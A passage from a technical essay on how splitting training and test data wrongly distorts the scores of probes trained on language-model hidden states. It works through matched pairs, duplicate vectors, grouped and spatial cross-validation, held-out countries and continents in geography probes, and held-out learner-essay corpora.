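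The detectors may differ because they use different inputs. The hidden state at the end of an answer carries information about the person the answer names. If a model is usually wrong about an obscure chemist, the MLP can learn to classify answers that name this chemist as wrong, which helps only on other questions about the same chemist. The perturbation detector relies largely on differences between the model's responses to two versions of one question. In the additive model of group and label, the group part is the same in both versions, so subtracting removes it.

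That explanation is incomplete, because about half of the 127 numbers come from ordinary hidden states, compressed to a few dozen dimensions, rather than from differences. In a separate comparison by person on the known questions, Tong and colleagues trained a detector on hidden states recorded without interference, and it scored 0.894 for Llama. Adding the changes in the hidden states raised this only to 0.910, whereas for Qwen it raised the score from 0.762 to 0.853. For Llama, then, the advantage over the MLP must come largely from other parts of the method, such as the inclusion of hidden states for the alternative answer, the compression or the strong penalty on large weights. Testing the detector without interference on the random split would show whether it also avoids memorising people.

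Each question also involves two people, so a row can belong to two groups, like the word pairs in the study of lexical memorisation. If the folds group rows by only one of these people, the other may still appear in both training and test data, and even the grouped scores would be somewhat too high.

A test on other subjects avoids this, because it shares no people with the training data. Tong and colleagues trained detectors on the known Llama questions about scientists and applied them unchanged to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The perturbation detector scored 0.931, while a detector using the same kind of hidden state as the MLP scored 0.677. The perturbation detector probably scored higher than it did on the scientists because the new questions are easier, covering only subjects that the model knows, many of them famous. The other detector scored lower than it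 did on the scientists, despite the easier questions.

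## Matched pairs with opposite labels, and duplicated vectors

Almost every hallucination detector scored higher when training and test data shared questions or people. In a dataset of matched pairs, where each pair has one row with each label, splitting pairs between training and test data can push a score far below chance. Splitting duplicated hidden states this way raises the score instead, because the copies usually have the same label.

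### One question with two contexts

Language models sometimes give an answer learned in training even when the prompt contains a passage that contradicts it. Researchers study this with NQ-Swap, a dataset built by the method of *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), which replaces the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each entry as one question with two contexts, one that supports what the model learned in training and one that conflicts with it. For example, one version of a passage might credit Bram Stoker with *Dracula*, while an otherwise identical version credits Jules Verne.

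Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last prompt token to distinguish the two versions of each question. Each layer had 852 hidden states, two for each of 426 questions. When rows were split at random, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%. When both versions of each question were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy at layer 8 was 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%.

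The 24.4% is too low to be bad luck. If Yen held out a fifth of the rows, or about 170, guessing would score between 42% and 58% in 19 splits out of 20. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) had already used a grouped split on this dataset, keeping the training and test questions separate.

### Why the twin misleads the probe

Call the other row of a pair the *twin*. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test row the label of the closest training row, shows the problem most directly. In the additive model of group and label, suppose that the squared length is A = 100 for the group part, B = 1 for the label part and E = 10 for the noise. The squared distances from a test row to the training rows are then about:

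- 4B + 2E = 24 to its twin, which has the opposite label
- 2A + 2E = 220 to a row with the same label from another question
- 2A + 4B + 2E = 224 to a row with the opposite label from another question

A test row's twin has the opposite label and is by far its closest neighbor, so the classifier is wrong whenever the twin is in the training set. With 80% of rows in training, this happens for about 80% of test rows. If the classifier guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is about 10%. Leaving out one row at a time would lower it to zero, because the twin would always be in the training set. Rows from other questions with the right label are closer than the twin only when B exceeds half of A.

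A linear probe makes the same error when the layer does not encode the label. Suppose B is zero and the probe fits its training labels exactly, with a total of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Hidden states from different questions are nearly perpendicular, so the probe can fit a training row h₁ with label y₁ only by including a multiple of that row in its weights:

w = y₁·h₁ / (A + E) + terms for other questions

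The twin h₂ shares the group part of h₁ but not its noise. Its total is therefore

w·h₂ ≈ y₁·A / (A + E)

With the numbers above, this is 0.91·y₁. The test row gets 91% of its twin's total, with the same sign, but has the opposite label.

A linear probe starts predicting correctly much sooner than nearest neighbour as the label becomes better encoded. The sum-of-rows probe is right once n·B exceeds A. With 680 training rows and the numbers above, n·B is 680 and A is 100, so this probe is right where nearest neighbour is still wrong. A linear probe far below chance therefore suggests that the layer barely encodes the label, which fits the 56% that Yen found at layer 8 with the grouped split.

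The published scores give a rough idea of how strong the effect is in practice. If 80% of Yen's test rows had their twin in training, and the probe was right on 56% of the others, then it was right on only about 17% of the rows with a twin in training. The same calculation gives about 10% for the single-reply preference probe in Kirin's first version, where 74% of test replies had their partner in training.

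Flipping the predictions would raise the score from 24.4% to 75.6%, but the flipped probe would work only on questions whose other version someone had already labelled. On new questions it would be right 44% of the time.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also keeps pairs together, for a probe that separates preferences for immediate and long-term outcomes. The stated reason is that the probe could otherwise use the shared question text as a shortcut. The precaution is right, but that shortcut would mostly lead to wrong answers because the two rows of a pair have opposite labels.

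### The same mistake in the other direction

Kirin's first version contained a second probe with the same mistake and an inflated score. Its input was the difference Δ between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ with a positive label and −Δ with a negative one, and the split assigned rows at random between training and test sets. The probe had no constant term, so its weighted sum for −Δ was the negative of its weighted sum for Δ. If it classified one row correctly, it therefore classified the other correctly too. The probe scored 84.5% with this split, and 61.5% after pairs were kept together and a truncation error was corrected.

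For a linear probe, the direction therefore depends both on the opposite labels and on whether the two vectors point the same way after the average hidden state across all rows is subtracted.

| Two related rows | Labels | Dot product of the vectors | Effect of a row-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with two contexts | opposite | positive | lowers the score |
| A difference and its negative | opposite | negative | raises the score |
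| One vector stored twice | same | positive | raises the score |

The inflated score is the more dangerous of the two because it looks like success. Kirin's remedy for both is to check that no pair has rows on both sides of the split.

### Scores below chance without a shared group

A probe can score below chance even with cross-validation that keeps groups whole. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) give an example from brain imaging. An experiment measures conditions A and B once in each of four runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, to cancel any effect of order. Suppose the conditions do not differ, but the first measurement in a run is always 10 and the second always 20.

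If we leave out a run in which A came first, A has the values 10, 20 and 20 in the three remaining runs and B has 20, 10 and 10, so a classifier learns that high values mean A. In the left-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens for every run, and accuracy is 0% even though no split has the same run in both its training and test data. The order was balanced over the whole experiment, but removing one run always leaves more runs of the opposite order in the training data. Leaving out two runs at a time, one of each order, restores 50% accuracy. Choosing the order at random for each run also gives 50% on average, but any single experiment with four runs would score 0%, 75% or 100%.

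A set of captions could have this problem if the true caption came first for half of the photographs and second for the other half, and its position affected the hidden state. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same cross-validation on the design variables instead of the data. In their example, the trial number alone scores 0%, which identifies the cause. For NQ-Swap, one could replace each hidden state with a code for its question. The code contains no information about the context, so it should score 50%. With a row-level split that trains on 80% of the rows, it would score about 10%, and the analyst would discover the problem before running the language model.

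Some data can make a classifier score below chance even when the split has no flaw. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) uses the four corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners have the same label. If a classifier trains on any three corners, the two nearest the held-out corner have the wrong label. Austin and colleagues showed that small differences between classes in training set size can also lower scores. To check whether twins are responsible, one can score the test rows that have a twin in the training set separately from those that don't. If only the rows with a twin score below chance, the pairs are the likely cause.

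### Identical vectors in training and test folds

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, came across duplicated vectors while testing a control. The study used LoRA to train two variants of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and then trained probes to tell the variants' hidden states apart. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and learns small additions to them. Any two models trained this way might differ recognisably regardless of what they learned. To test this, Zolfaghari trained two control models on random data unrelated to honesty and fitted a probe to tell which of them a hidden state came from.

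The controls were meant to be uninformative, but the AUROC was close to 1.0 with `StratifiedKFold`. Each row was an average over the tokens of a response, and short or formulaic responses had produced identical or nearly identical averages. Zolfaghari checked for leakage in three steps:

1. Compare all pairs of vectors for bitwise equality, meaning that every stored digit is the same.
2. For every identical pair, look up the fold of each member. A pair in two different folds is a leak.
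3. Give all copies of a vector one cluster identifier, and use it as the group in `GroupKFold`.

A linear probe gives identical vectors identical scores. If a test row has a copy with the same label in training, the probe gets the test row right whenever it gets the copy right. Suppose a probe fits its training data perfectly but has learned nothing general, so its accuracy on new vectors is 50%. If half of the test rows have a copy in training, its test accuracy is 75%. Reaching 99% would require copies of 98% of the test rows.

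Duplicates alone could therefore produce a score near the ceiling only if they made up nearly the whole dataset. The corrected results confirm that they were not the main cause. With clusters kept together, the AUROC at layer 1 was still between 0.9919 and 1.0, depending on the model, and every model reached 1.0 at some layer. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the correction lowered the layer 1 scores by at most 0.0081, and Zolfaghari treats the result as a real trace of LoRA training. Removing the leak showed that the controls were informative after all, which is a bigger problem than the leak for anyone who wants to read such probes as evidence about honesty.

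Grouping by question also had little effect. When Zolfaghari kept all rows of each question together in the probe for correct and incorrect training, the AUROC fell by at most 0.0192, and by less than 0.007 for most models.

No split can help a probe when identical vectors have opposite labels, because the probe has to give both the same answer. Kirin's second version kept pairs together but cut every conversation after 384 tokens. The two members of a pair differ only in the final reply, so in long conversations the cut removed the whole difference. In 649 of 8,000 test pairs, the model processed the same text twice (34 of these pairs were identical even before the cut). The difference between their hidden states was zero, so the probe's total was also zero, and the scoring rule counted every such pair as an error. Accuracy was 61.5% on the pairs that differed but 56.5% overall. Counting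 ties as half right gives an overall accuracy of 60.6%. Cutting from the start of the conversation instead keeps the replies.

### Two views of each image

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* trains image probes on data with the same structure as NQ-Swap. The probes distinguish a clean image from a copy in which the part that a question asks about is blurred. The 83 images were selected because blurring hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's predictions. Each image provides one clean row and one blurred row, for a total of 166, and both rows are always kept in the same fold.

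Probes on the image encoders of six vision-language models reached between 72% and 79%. On a separate CLIP encoder, the accuracies in the five folds were 82.4%, 85.3%, 88.2%, 78.1% and 78.1%, with a mean of 82%. These five accuracies fit a split by image rather than by row. Dividing 83 whole images into five folds gives three folds of 34 rows and two of 32, and the accuracies match 28, 29 and 30 correct rows out of 34, and 25 out of 32 in both smaller folds. If single rows had been split instead, most folds would have had 33 rows, and no number of correct rows out of 33 gives any of these percentages.

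The study does not report a row-level score, but it would probably have been lower. A clean image and its blurred version share most of their content, and with only about 133 training rows, the label's direction is less likely to outweigh the twin's influence than in NQ-Swap. A lower score would have weakened the study's main argument that the encoders register the blur while the models' answers rarely change (in 2% to 11% of cases). The study reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between the probe's accuracy and the rate of changed answers. Since a probe can reach 50% accuracy by guessing, the gap would be at least 0.39 even if the encoders did not register the blur at all.

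The split also needs a fixed software version. The mean accuracy was 0.824 with one release of scikit-learn and 0.813 with a neighbouring one, a difference of about two rows. The accuracy changed because `GroupKFold` assigned the images to different folds. It sorts groups by size, and all 83 groups have two rows, so the folds may depend on how each release breaks ties.

### Finding groups that no column records

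Yen and Kirin knew which rows formed a pair, but Zolfaghari had to find the duplicates. When the groups are not known in advance, it helps to start with the search that needs the least compute and then look for any groups it missed.

The first check is for exact copies. Comparing the inputs after tokenising and truncating them would have found Kirin's 649 pairs, and comparing the vectors found Zolfaghari's clusters. For a large dataset, computing a hash (a short code) of each vector finds the copies without comparing every pair. But one text can produce slightly different vectors when processed twice. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the number of inputs processed together. The effect on the hidden states of prompts is small, but a bitwise check misses a copy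 if even one digit differs. Comparing the inputs as well avoids this. Neither comparison finds texts that differ only by a comma.

A search for near-duplicates ranks pairs of rows by similarity, for example by the cosine between hidden states after subtracting their mean. It is hard to choose how similar two rows must be to count as near-duplicates. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) searched for copies among brain scans with perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar codes. Brain scans resemble one another so closely that the hashes also matched different images, so Asare compared the pixels of each candidate pair. After this check, 36% of the test images still had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six image classifiers scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 test images that had no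 duplicate or patient in common with the training data. Some of that drop may occur because those 773 images are harder to classify, as with the one-off purchases in Gupta's study.

Searching the hidden states for matched pairs can also miss those with opposite labels, because the two members of such a pair lie far apart at a layer that encodes the label strongly. In Shalankin's study, the hidden states of an image with and without a printed number differed so much at one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B that no sensible threshold would have matched them. Searching the inputs or an early layer is safer.

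Shared identifiers, such as a question number, a file name or a patient code, link related samples that do not look alike. They fail when the codes are missing or when one source has several codes. Asare could recover patient codes for only one of the collections that made up the dataset. In *bioLeak* (2026), an analysis of gene activity that held out whole studies still contained 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples, probably including patients who appeared in more than one study. *bioLeak* argues that these pairs do not inflate the score because samples from one study stay together, but holding out a study still separates its samples from near-duplicates in other studies.

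Grouping by question number has a similar weakness in NQ-Swap. Its questions come from Natural Questions, where many questions and answers resemble each other, so *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* separately scores questions whose answers also occur in training. This probably does little harm to Yen's probe, because a similar question in the training set adds one row of each label, and in the sum-of-rows model the two rows' influences cancel.

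`GroupKFold` accepts only one group per row, so multiple keys have to be combined into one. Two rows are linked if they share a value in any key, and all rows connected by a chain of links go in the same group.

| Row | Question | Duplicate cluster | Person | Merged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | a | Curie | 1 |
| 2 | Q1 | b | Curie | 1 |
| 3 | Q2 | b | Meitner | 1 |
| 4 | Q3 | c | Meitner | 1 |
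| 5 | Q4 | d | Noether | 2 |
| 6 | Q5 | e | Noether | 2 |

Rows 1 and 4 have nothing in common, but row 1 shares a question with row 2, row 2 shares a cluster with row 3, and row 3 shares a person with row 4. Putting rows 1 and 4 in different folds would therefore separate at least one pair of linked rows. SciPy's `connected_components` function finds groups of rows connected in this way from a list of links.

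Merging misses any link that no key records, and one false match can join two large groups. Enough links can join all units into one group, leaving nothing to split. *Assessment of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Accuracy via Matching* (2020), which also matches before splitting, notes this extreme case.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses a dataset that places 44 professions in each of five sentence frames, giving 220 contexts. Each context has matched versions, such as one about a man and one about a woman. The folds keep all versions of a context together, but a profession can appear in training in one frame and in the test set in another. Linking all contexts that share a profession or a frame would join all 220 into a single group, so the analyst has to choose which to hold out. For example, the analyst could hold out professions in one run and frames in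 another, and report both scores.

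## Places and corpora: how large a unit to hold out

Unlike a profession or a sentence frame, which has clear boundaries, a place lies in a city, a country and a continent at once, so an analyst who groups places has to choose how large a group to hold out. Probes that predict where places are do well on held-out places and worse on held-out countries. On held-out continents, they do little better than a probe that ignores its input.

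### Countries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 language models. They took the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude. On held-out places, R² was 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.911 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They also built similar datasets for the United States and New York City, and three for predicting dates.

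Gurnee and Tegmark's default split already kept buildings of the same New York complex together, as well as works by the same author or artist. But in the world dataset, places from one country could appear in both the training and test sets. Gurnee and Tegmark explain the problem with this. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, which marks only that a place belongs to it. A probe could give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Japanese one a weight of 36, and so put every place at about the latitude of its country's centre. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model would represent only which country each place belongs to.

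To test this, they held out whole countries, states, centuries and other blocks. For each place, they calculated the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This *proximity error* is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for a random one. The table lists the proximity error for the largest model.

| Dataset | Block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
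|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays far below 0.5. The probes tend to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned coordinates of its own, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model could instead have features for membership in regions that don't follow national borders.

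A rough calculation supports that concession. Suppose a probe could recover only the continent and put every place near its continent's centre. For a given place, about half of the places on the same continent would have predictions closer to its true location than its own prediction. The largest continent in the dataset has about 30% of the places, so the error would be about 0.15 there and less elsewhere. Allowing for places near the edge of a continent, the average would be roughly 0.1 to 0.15. The error for held-out countries, 0.164, is no better.

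In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) held out whole continents of the same dataset. For Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.89 for both coordinates under a random five-fold split. With continents held out, it fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The table shows the median error in degrees.

| Held-out continent | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
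| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 3 | 8 |

Zero is the wrong reference point for a negative R² here, because it is the score for predicting the mean of all the places, which cannot be computed from the four training continents. When the Americas are held out, the mean longitude of the remaining places moves east, away from the places to be predicted. Suppose the continents have rough centres at 90° west for the Americas, 10° east for Europe, 90° east for Asia, 20° east for Africa and 145° east for Oceania. Given the number of places on each continent, a probe that always predicted its training mean would then have an R² of about −0.7 for longitude. The −0.64 for Llama-2-7B is therefore close to the score of a probe with no information. Austin and colleagues described the same kind of bias for classifiers.

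Holding out a continent also forces the probe to extrapolate. Without the Americas, almost no training place lies west of the Azores. Longitude is also circular. Places at 170° east and 170° west are 20° apart, but a linear probe treats them as 340° apart. The median longitude error for Oceania with another model, Pythia-2.8B, was 181.0°, although no two longitudes differ by more than 180°. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) used the same places and found signs that a model may represent longitude as a circle. A probe that predicted a point on the circle would make the continental test fairer.

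The difference between filling a gap and extrapolating is clearer for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with about equal numbers of deaths, and held out each in turn. For the three middle periods, Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years, compared with 101 years under a random split. For the first and last periods it was 509 and 337 years. Each middle period lasts a little over 200 years, so guessing its midpoint would do better, with an error of about 55 years. Still, the results for these periods help explain why holding out a single century barely changed Gurnee and Tegmark's results, because most centuries have training data on both sides.

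### Is there a map in the model?

Barenholtz estimates that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude is between countries. Knowing only a place's country therefore gives an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes reached. This is the same problem as in the fourteen-city example, but with much less variance within the groups. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

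Much simpler models contain a good deal of the same information. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in text. The average vector of the words in a place's name predicted latitude with an R² of 0.47 and longitude with an R² of 0.53. Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, reached 0.79 for both, against 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The median error was 758 km for Llama-2-7B and 2,448 km for Wikipedia2Vec, even though Wikipedia2Vec was given the identity of each place and Llama-2 had to infer it from the name.

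One of Barenholtz's own results suggests that the hidden states hold more than which country a place is in. After Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country, a newly trained probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, which country labels could not produce. The original probe probably captured less of this finer information because nearly all the variance it had to explain lay between countries. Removing what GloVe could still predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so word associations account for only part of the order within countries.

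Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding of held-out places cannot distinguish a model of the world from associations between words, but does not claim that language models lack a model of the world. The experiments use models with up to 7 billion parameters, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's best results come from a model ten times larger. The experiments also don't address Gurnee and Tegmark's other evidence, such as an experiment in which changing one neuron's activation changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, film or book.

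In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why word associations carry coordinates. They assume that how often two place names appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between the places. For evenly spaced places, they prove that word vectors trained on such text vary as sine and cosine waves of the coordinates. A linear probe can then rebuild a coordinate by adding waves of different lengths. This sum need not match the coordinate outside the range where the probe was fitted, which may be another reason why probes do so badly on held-out continents.

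The size of the held-out area can also change which method performs better. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained language models on text from Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Models given the coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions for locations in the training data. In districts withheld from training, models did better when given the location as a continuous vector, in which nearby points have similar values. A coordinate written as text works well as a unique name for a known location, but two neighbouring coordinates may share few tokens.

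### Tiles on a map

Nearby places tend to have similar rents, soils and weather, a pattern statisticians call *spatial autocorrelation*. If a test place lies next to a training place, its value is "partially known before prediction" (documentation for BORG, a software package for checking data splits). No column in the dataset marks such neighbours as a group. The usual remedy, *spatial blocking*, is to lay a grid over the map and use each place's tile number as its group in `GroupKFold`.

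*CartoVec* (Gursoy, 2026) used this method to evaluate a network that turns a pair of coordinates into 64 numbers. The network learned to predict map features such as land use, roads and shops in the northeastern United States. Gursoy then froze it and trained probes on its output to predict census figures for 48,087 neighbourhoods, as well as Airbnb prices and crime in Philadelphia. For the census probes, Gursoy randomly assigned tiles measuring 0.05° on each side (about 5.6 by 4.2 km near New York) to five folds, while balancing the number of neighbourhoods in each fold.

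Gursoy left no gap between training and test tiles. Each round used about 70% of the neighbourhoods for training and the rest for validation and testing. If the same share applies to tiles, the chance that a test tile has no training tile among the four bordering it is about 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Every point in a tile is within about 2.1 km of its edge, so in built-up areas most test neighbourhoods had training neighbourhoods a short drive away.

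Two of Gursoy's baselines show how well a probe can predict from position alone. One receives only latitude and longitude. The other, random Fourier features, receives 256 waves computed from those coordinates, which make it easier to fit a value that rises and falls across the map. The table gives R² on held-out tiles.

| Target | Latitude and longitude | Random Fourier features | CartoVec |
|---|---|---|---|
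| Home value | 0.488 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Gross rent | 0.327 | 0.390 | 0.434 |
| Airbnb price | −0.004 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| Population density | 0.441 | 0.631 | 0.883 |
| Household income | 0.063 | 0.152 | 0.429 |
| Education | 0.095 | 0.188 | 0.492 |

CartoVec adds only 0.015 to the waves' score for Airbnb prices, but 0.304 for education. Position alone explains most of the R² of 0.434 for rent, but little of the similar R² of 0.429 for income. Reporting a position-only baseline next to every blocked score makes this difference visible, just as a word-identity baseline did for pairs of words.

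The position-only scores partly reflect real regional differences, not just leakage. Homes around New York cost more than homes in rural Pennsylvania, and a probe that has learned this will be right about new tiles in both areas, though it would be no help in Ohio. The scores also depend on the type of probe. On raw coordinates, the best neural network reached an R² of 0.488 for home value, while a linear probe scored −0.095 because it can fit only a steady slope across the whole region.

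Adding a gap to Gursoy's folds would remove most of the training data. To separate training and test data by one tile, the analyst would have to drop every training tile that touches a test tile, including at the corners. If a fifth of the tiles were test tiles scattered over the map, the chance that none of a training tile's eight neighbours was a test tile would be only 0.8⁸, or 17%. Gaps are more practical with a few large blocks, because a smaller share of the training tiles lies near a border.

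CartoVec learned from map features throughout the Northeast, including those in the test tiles, so even with a wide gap, the scores would apply only to new tiles in a region covered by its training. Training on those features is fair for its intended use, since maps are available wherever someone might want a prediction, and the network never trained on the census figures.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

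Ecologists have argued for years about whether blocking gives the right answer. In Gursoy's summary, the case for blocking rests on two papers. In 2017, Roberts and colleagues showed that ignoring dependence between observations can make prediction error look too small, and recommended blocked cross-validation. In 2020, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues found in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that the apparent accuracy of forest biomass maps dropped sharply under spatial validation.

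The best-known reply to arguments for spatial cross-validation is *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021). It recommends *probability sampling*, which means choosing test locations at random from the whole mapped area, with known probabilities, and measuring the map's error there. The average error at those locations, weighted if some were more likely to be chosen, is an unbiased estimate of the average error over the area. This holds however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other, because it depends only on how the locations were chosen, not on assumptions about the landscape.

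Both blocked and random folds can misestimate a map's error. Suppose foresters map the biomass of a country from plots on an even grid, 10 km apart. Every point on the map is then within about 7 km of a plot. If they test the map by holding out blocks 100 km wide, most test plots are much farther from the nearest training plot than any point on the finished map is from a plot, so the estimated error is too high. Now suppose that all the plots lie in a few nature reserves. With random folds, each test plot has a training plot a few hundred metres away, but most of the country is far from any plot, so the estimated error is too low. Testing on a separate random sample of the country gives the right average error in both cases.

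Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report a consensus that an independent probability sample is best for testing a map, but no agreement on what to do without one. Often no such sample exists, because much of the area is remote or the measurements are expensive. One option is to choose blocks so that the distances between test and training places resemble those between the points on the map and the available data.

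The two camps are mostly answering different questions, and the rule that the split follows the claim settles much of the dispute for probes.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The probe is accurate on average over a known region or list | A random sample of that region or list |
| The probe can fill gaps between places with known labels | Blocks about as far from the training data as the real gaps are |
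| The probe works in a region with no labels | The whole region held out |
| The layer encodes position beyond country membership | Whole countries held out, with the order of places inside each country scored separately |

Gurnee and Tegmark drew their places from a complete list of those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. A random test set from this list is a probability sample of it, so the R² of 0.911 is a sound estimate for other names on the list. Blocking by country would make that estimate less accurate, and is necessary only when the R² is meant as evidence that the model has a map.

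### Nine collections of learners' essays

Text collections raise the same question of how large a group to hold out. A group can be a topic, an exam, a language or a whole corpus, and the largest contains the others. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well the writer of an essay knows a foreign language. The 6,049 essays come from nine corpora in seven languages. Their labels follow the common European scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native writers, but the two highest levels are merged to give five in total.

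The measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large error. Number the levels 1 to 5 and square the difference between the true and the predicted level of each essay. Then

κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

where the chance value comes from pairing the same predictions with the essays at random. Perfect predictions give 1, and random ones give about 0. Predicting B2 for a B1 essay costs 1, and predicting it for an A1 essay costs 9.

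In the first test, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan mixed all nine corpora and held out 20% of the essays, stratified by level. At their best layers, the probes on the larger Qwen3 models had a kappa of about 0.7, with a maximum of 0.740. The second test held out one whole corpus at a time. The average kappa over all models, probes and layers fell from 0.587 in the first test to 0.379 in the second. A classifier that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The lead may be even smaller, since the model averages in the results table have a mean of about 0.36 for held-out corpora.

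Holding out whole corpora also changed the ranking of the models, as in other studies. Averaged over the five types of probe at their best layers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.712 on mixed corpora and 0.453 on held-out ones. The much smaller E5-Large scored 0.649 and 0.481, rising from fourth of the seven models to first.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of each corpus, such as its topics, language, type of task and method of rating, which differ a great deal between corpora. All the essays in one English corpus answer the same question, and one Portuguese corpus takes its levels from the course that each student attended. The mix of levels also differs. Judging from the published counts, a probe that only recognised the corpus and gave every essay the corpus's average level, rounded, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on the mixed essays. Giving every essay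 in a held-out corpus the same level would result in a kappa of 0.

However, some of the fall may come from the measure. Kappa compares a probe's squared error with the error expected by chance, which is smaller when the labels vary less. Suppose a probe is one level off for half of the essays and right for the rest, and its predictions have the same mix of levels as the labels. On all nine corpora together, the squared error expected by chance is 2.41, so kappa is 0.79. In the Italian corpus, where 96% of the essays are A2 or B1, the chance value is only 0.65 and kappa is 0.23. The same error rate could therefore give a much lower kappa in the second test if the first test pooled the corpora and the second averaged a separate kappa for each. This may partly explain why the simple baseline also drops, since it has little capacity to memorise topics. Computing a separate kappa for each corpus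 in the first test would show how large the effect is.

Holding out a corpus also changes several things at once. For five of the nine corpora, it removes the language from the training data. The other four are two English and two Portuguese corpora, so holding out one leaves another in the same language. The Czech, German and Italian corpora belong to one testing project, so holding out any of them leaves two with similar exams. Comparing these cases could help separate the effect of a new language from that of a new exam. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, one probe did worst on the Estonian and Arabic corpora, the only two outside the Indo-European family. But the Arabic corpus is also the smallest and has a narrow range of levels.

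Performance may drop much less when the held-out unit is smaller. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues, who held out one essay question at a time and still got a kappa of about 0.67. All of those essays came from similar groups of American students, so a probe can work on new questions answered by familiar kinds of students but fail on new languages and exams.

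### When grouping by problem changes nothing

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that a linear probe scored almost the same with stratified and grouped folds. They used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. Each problem has a clean version and one or more corrupted versions, in which an earlier step contains a wrong answer. The probe predicts from the hidden states whether the context is corrupted. The table gives its AUROC with stratified folds and with grouped folds, which keep all versions of a problem in one fold. The last column comes from a separate test described below.

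| Model | Stratified | Grouped by problem | Off-by-one errors held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

No score changed by more than 0.003. The two Qwen3-4B rows agree in every digit, so they may not be independent results, but the other three models are enough to show that the probe did not need to recognise a problem from its training data.

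The additive model of group and label predicts this result. Every problem has both clean and corrupted versions, as in the matched pairs, and an AUROC above 0.99 means that the label is encoded too strongly for related examples to distort the probe's predictions. The result therefore doesn't justify skipping grouping when a property is harder to decode or stays the same within a group.

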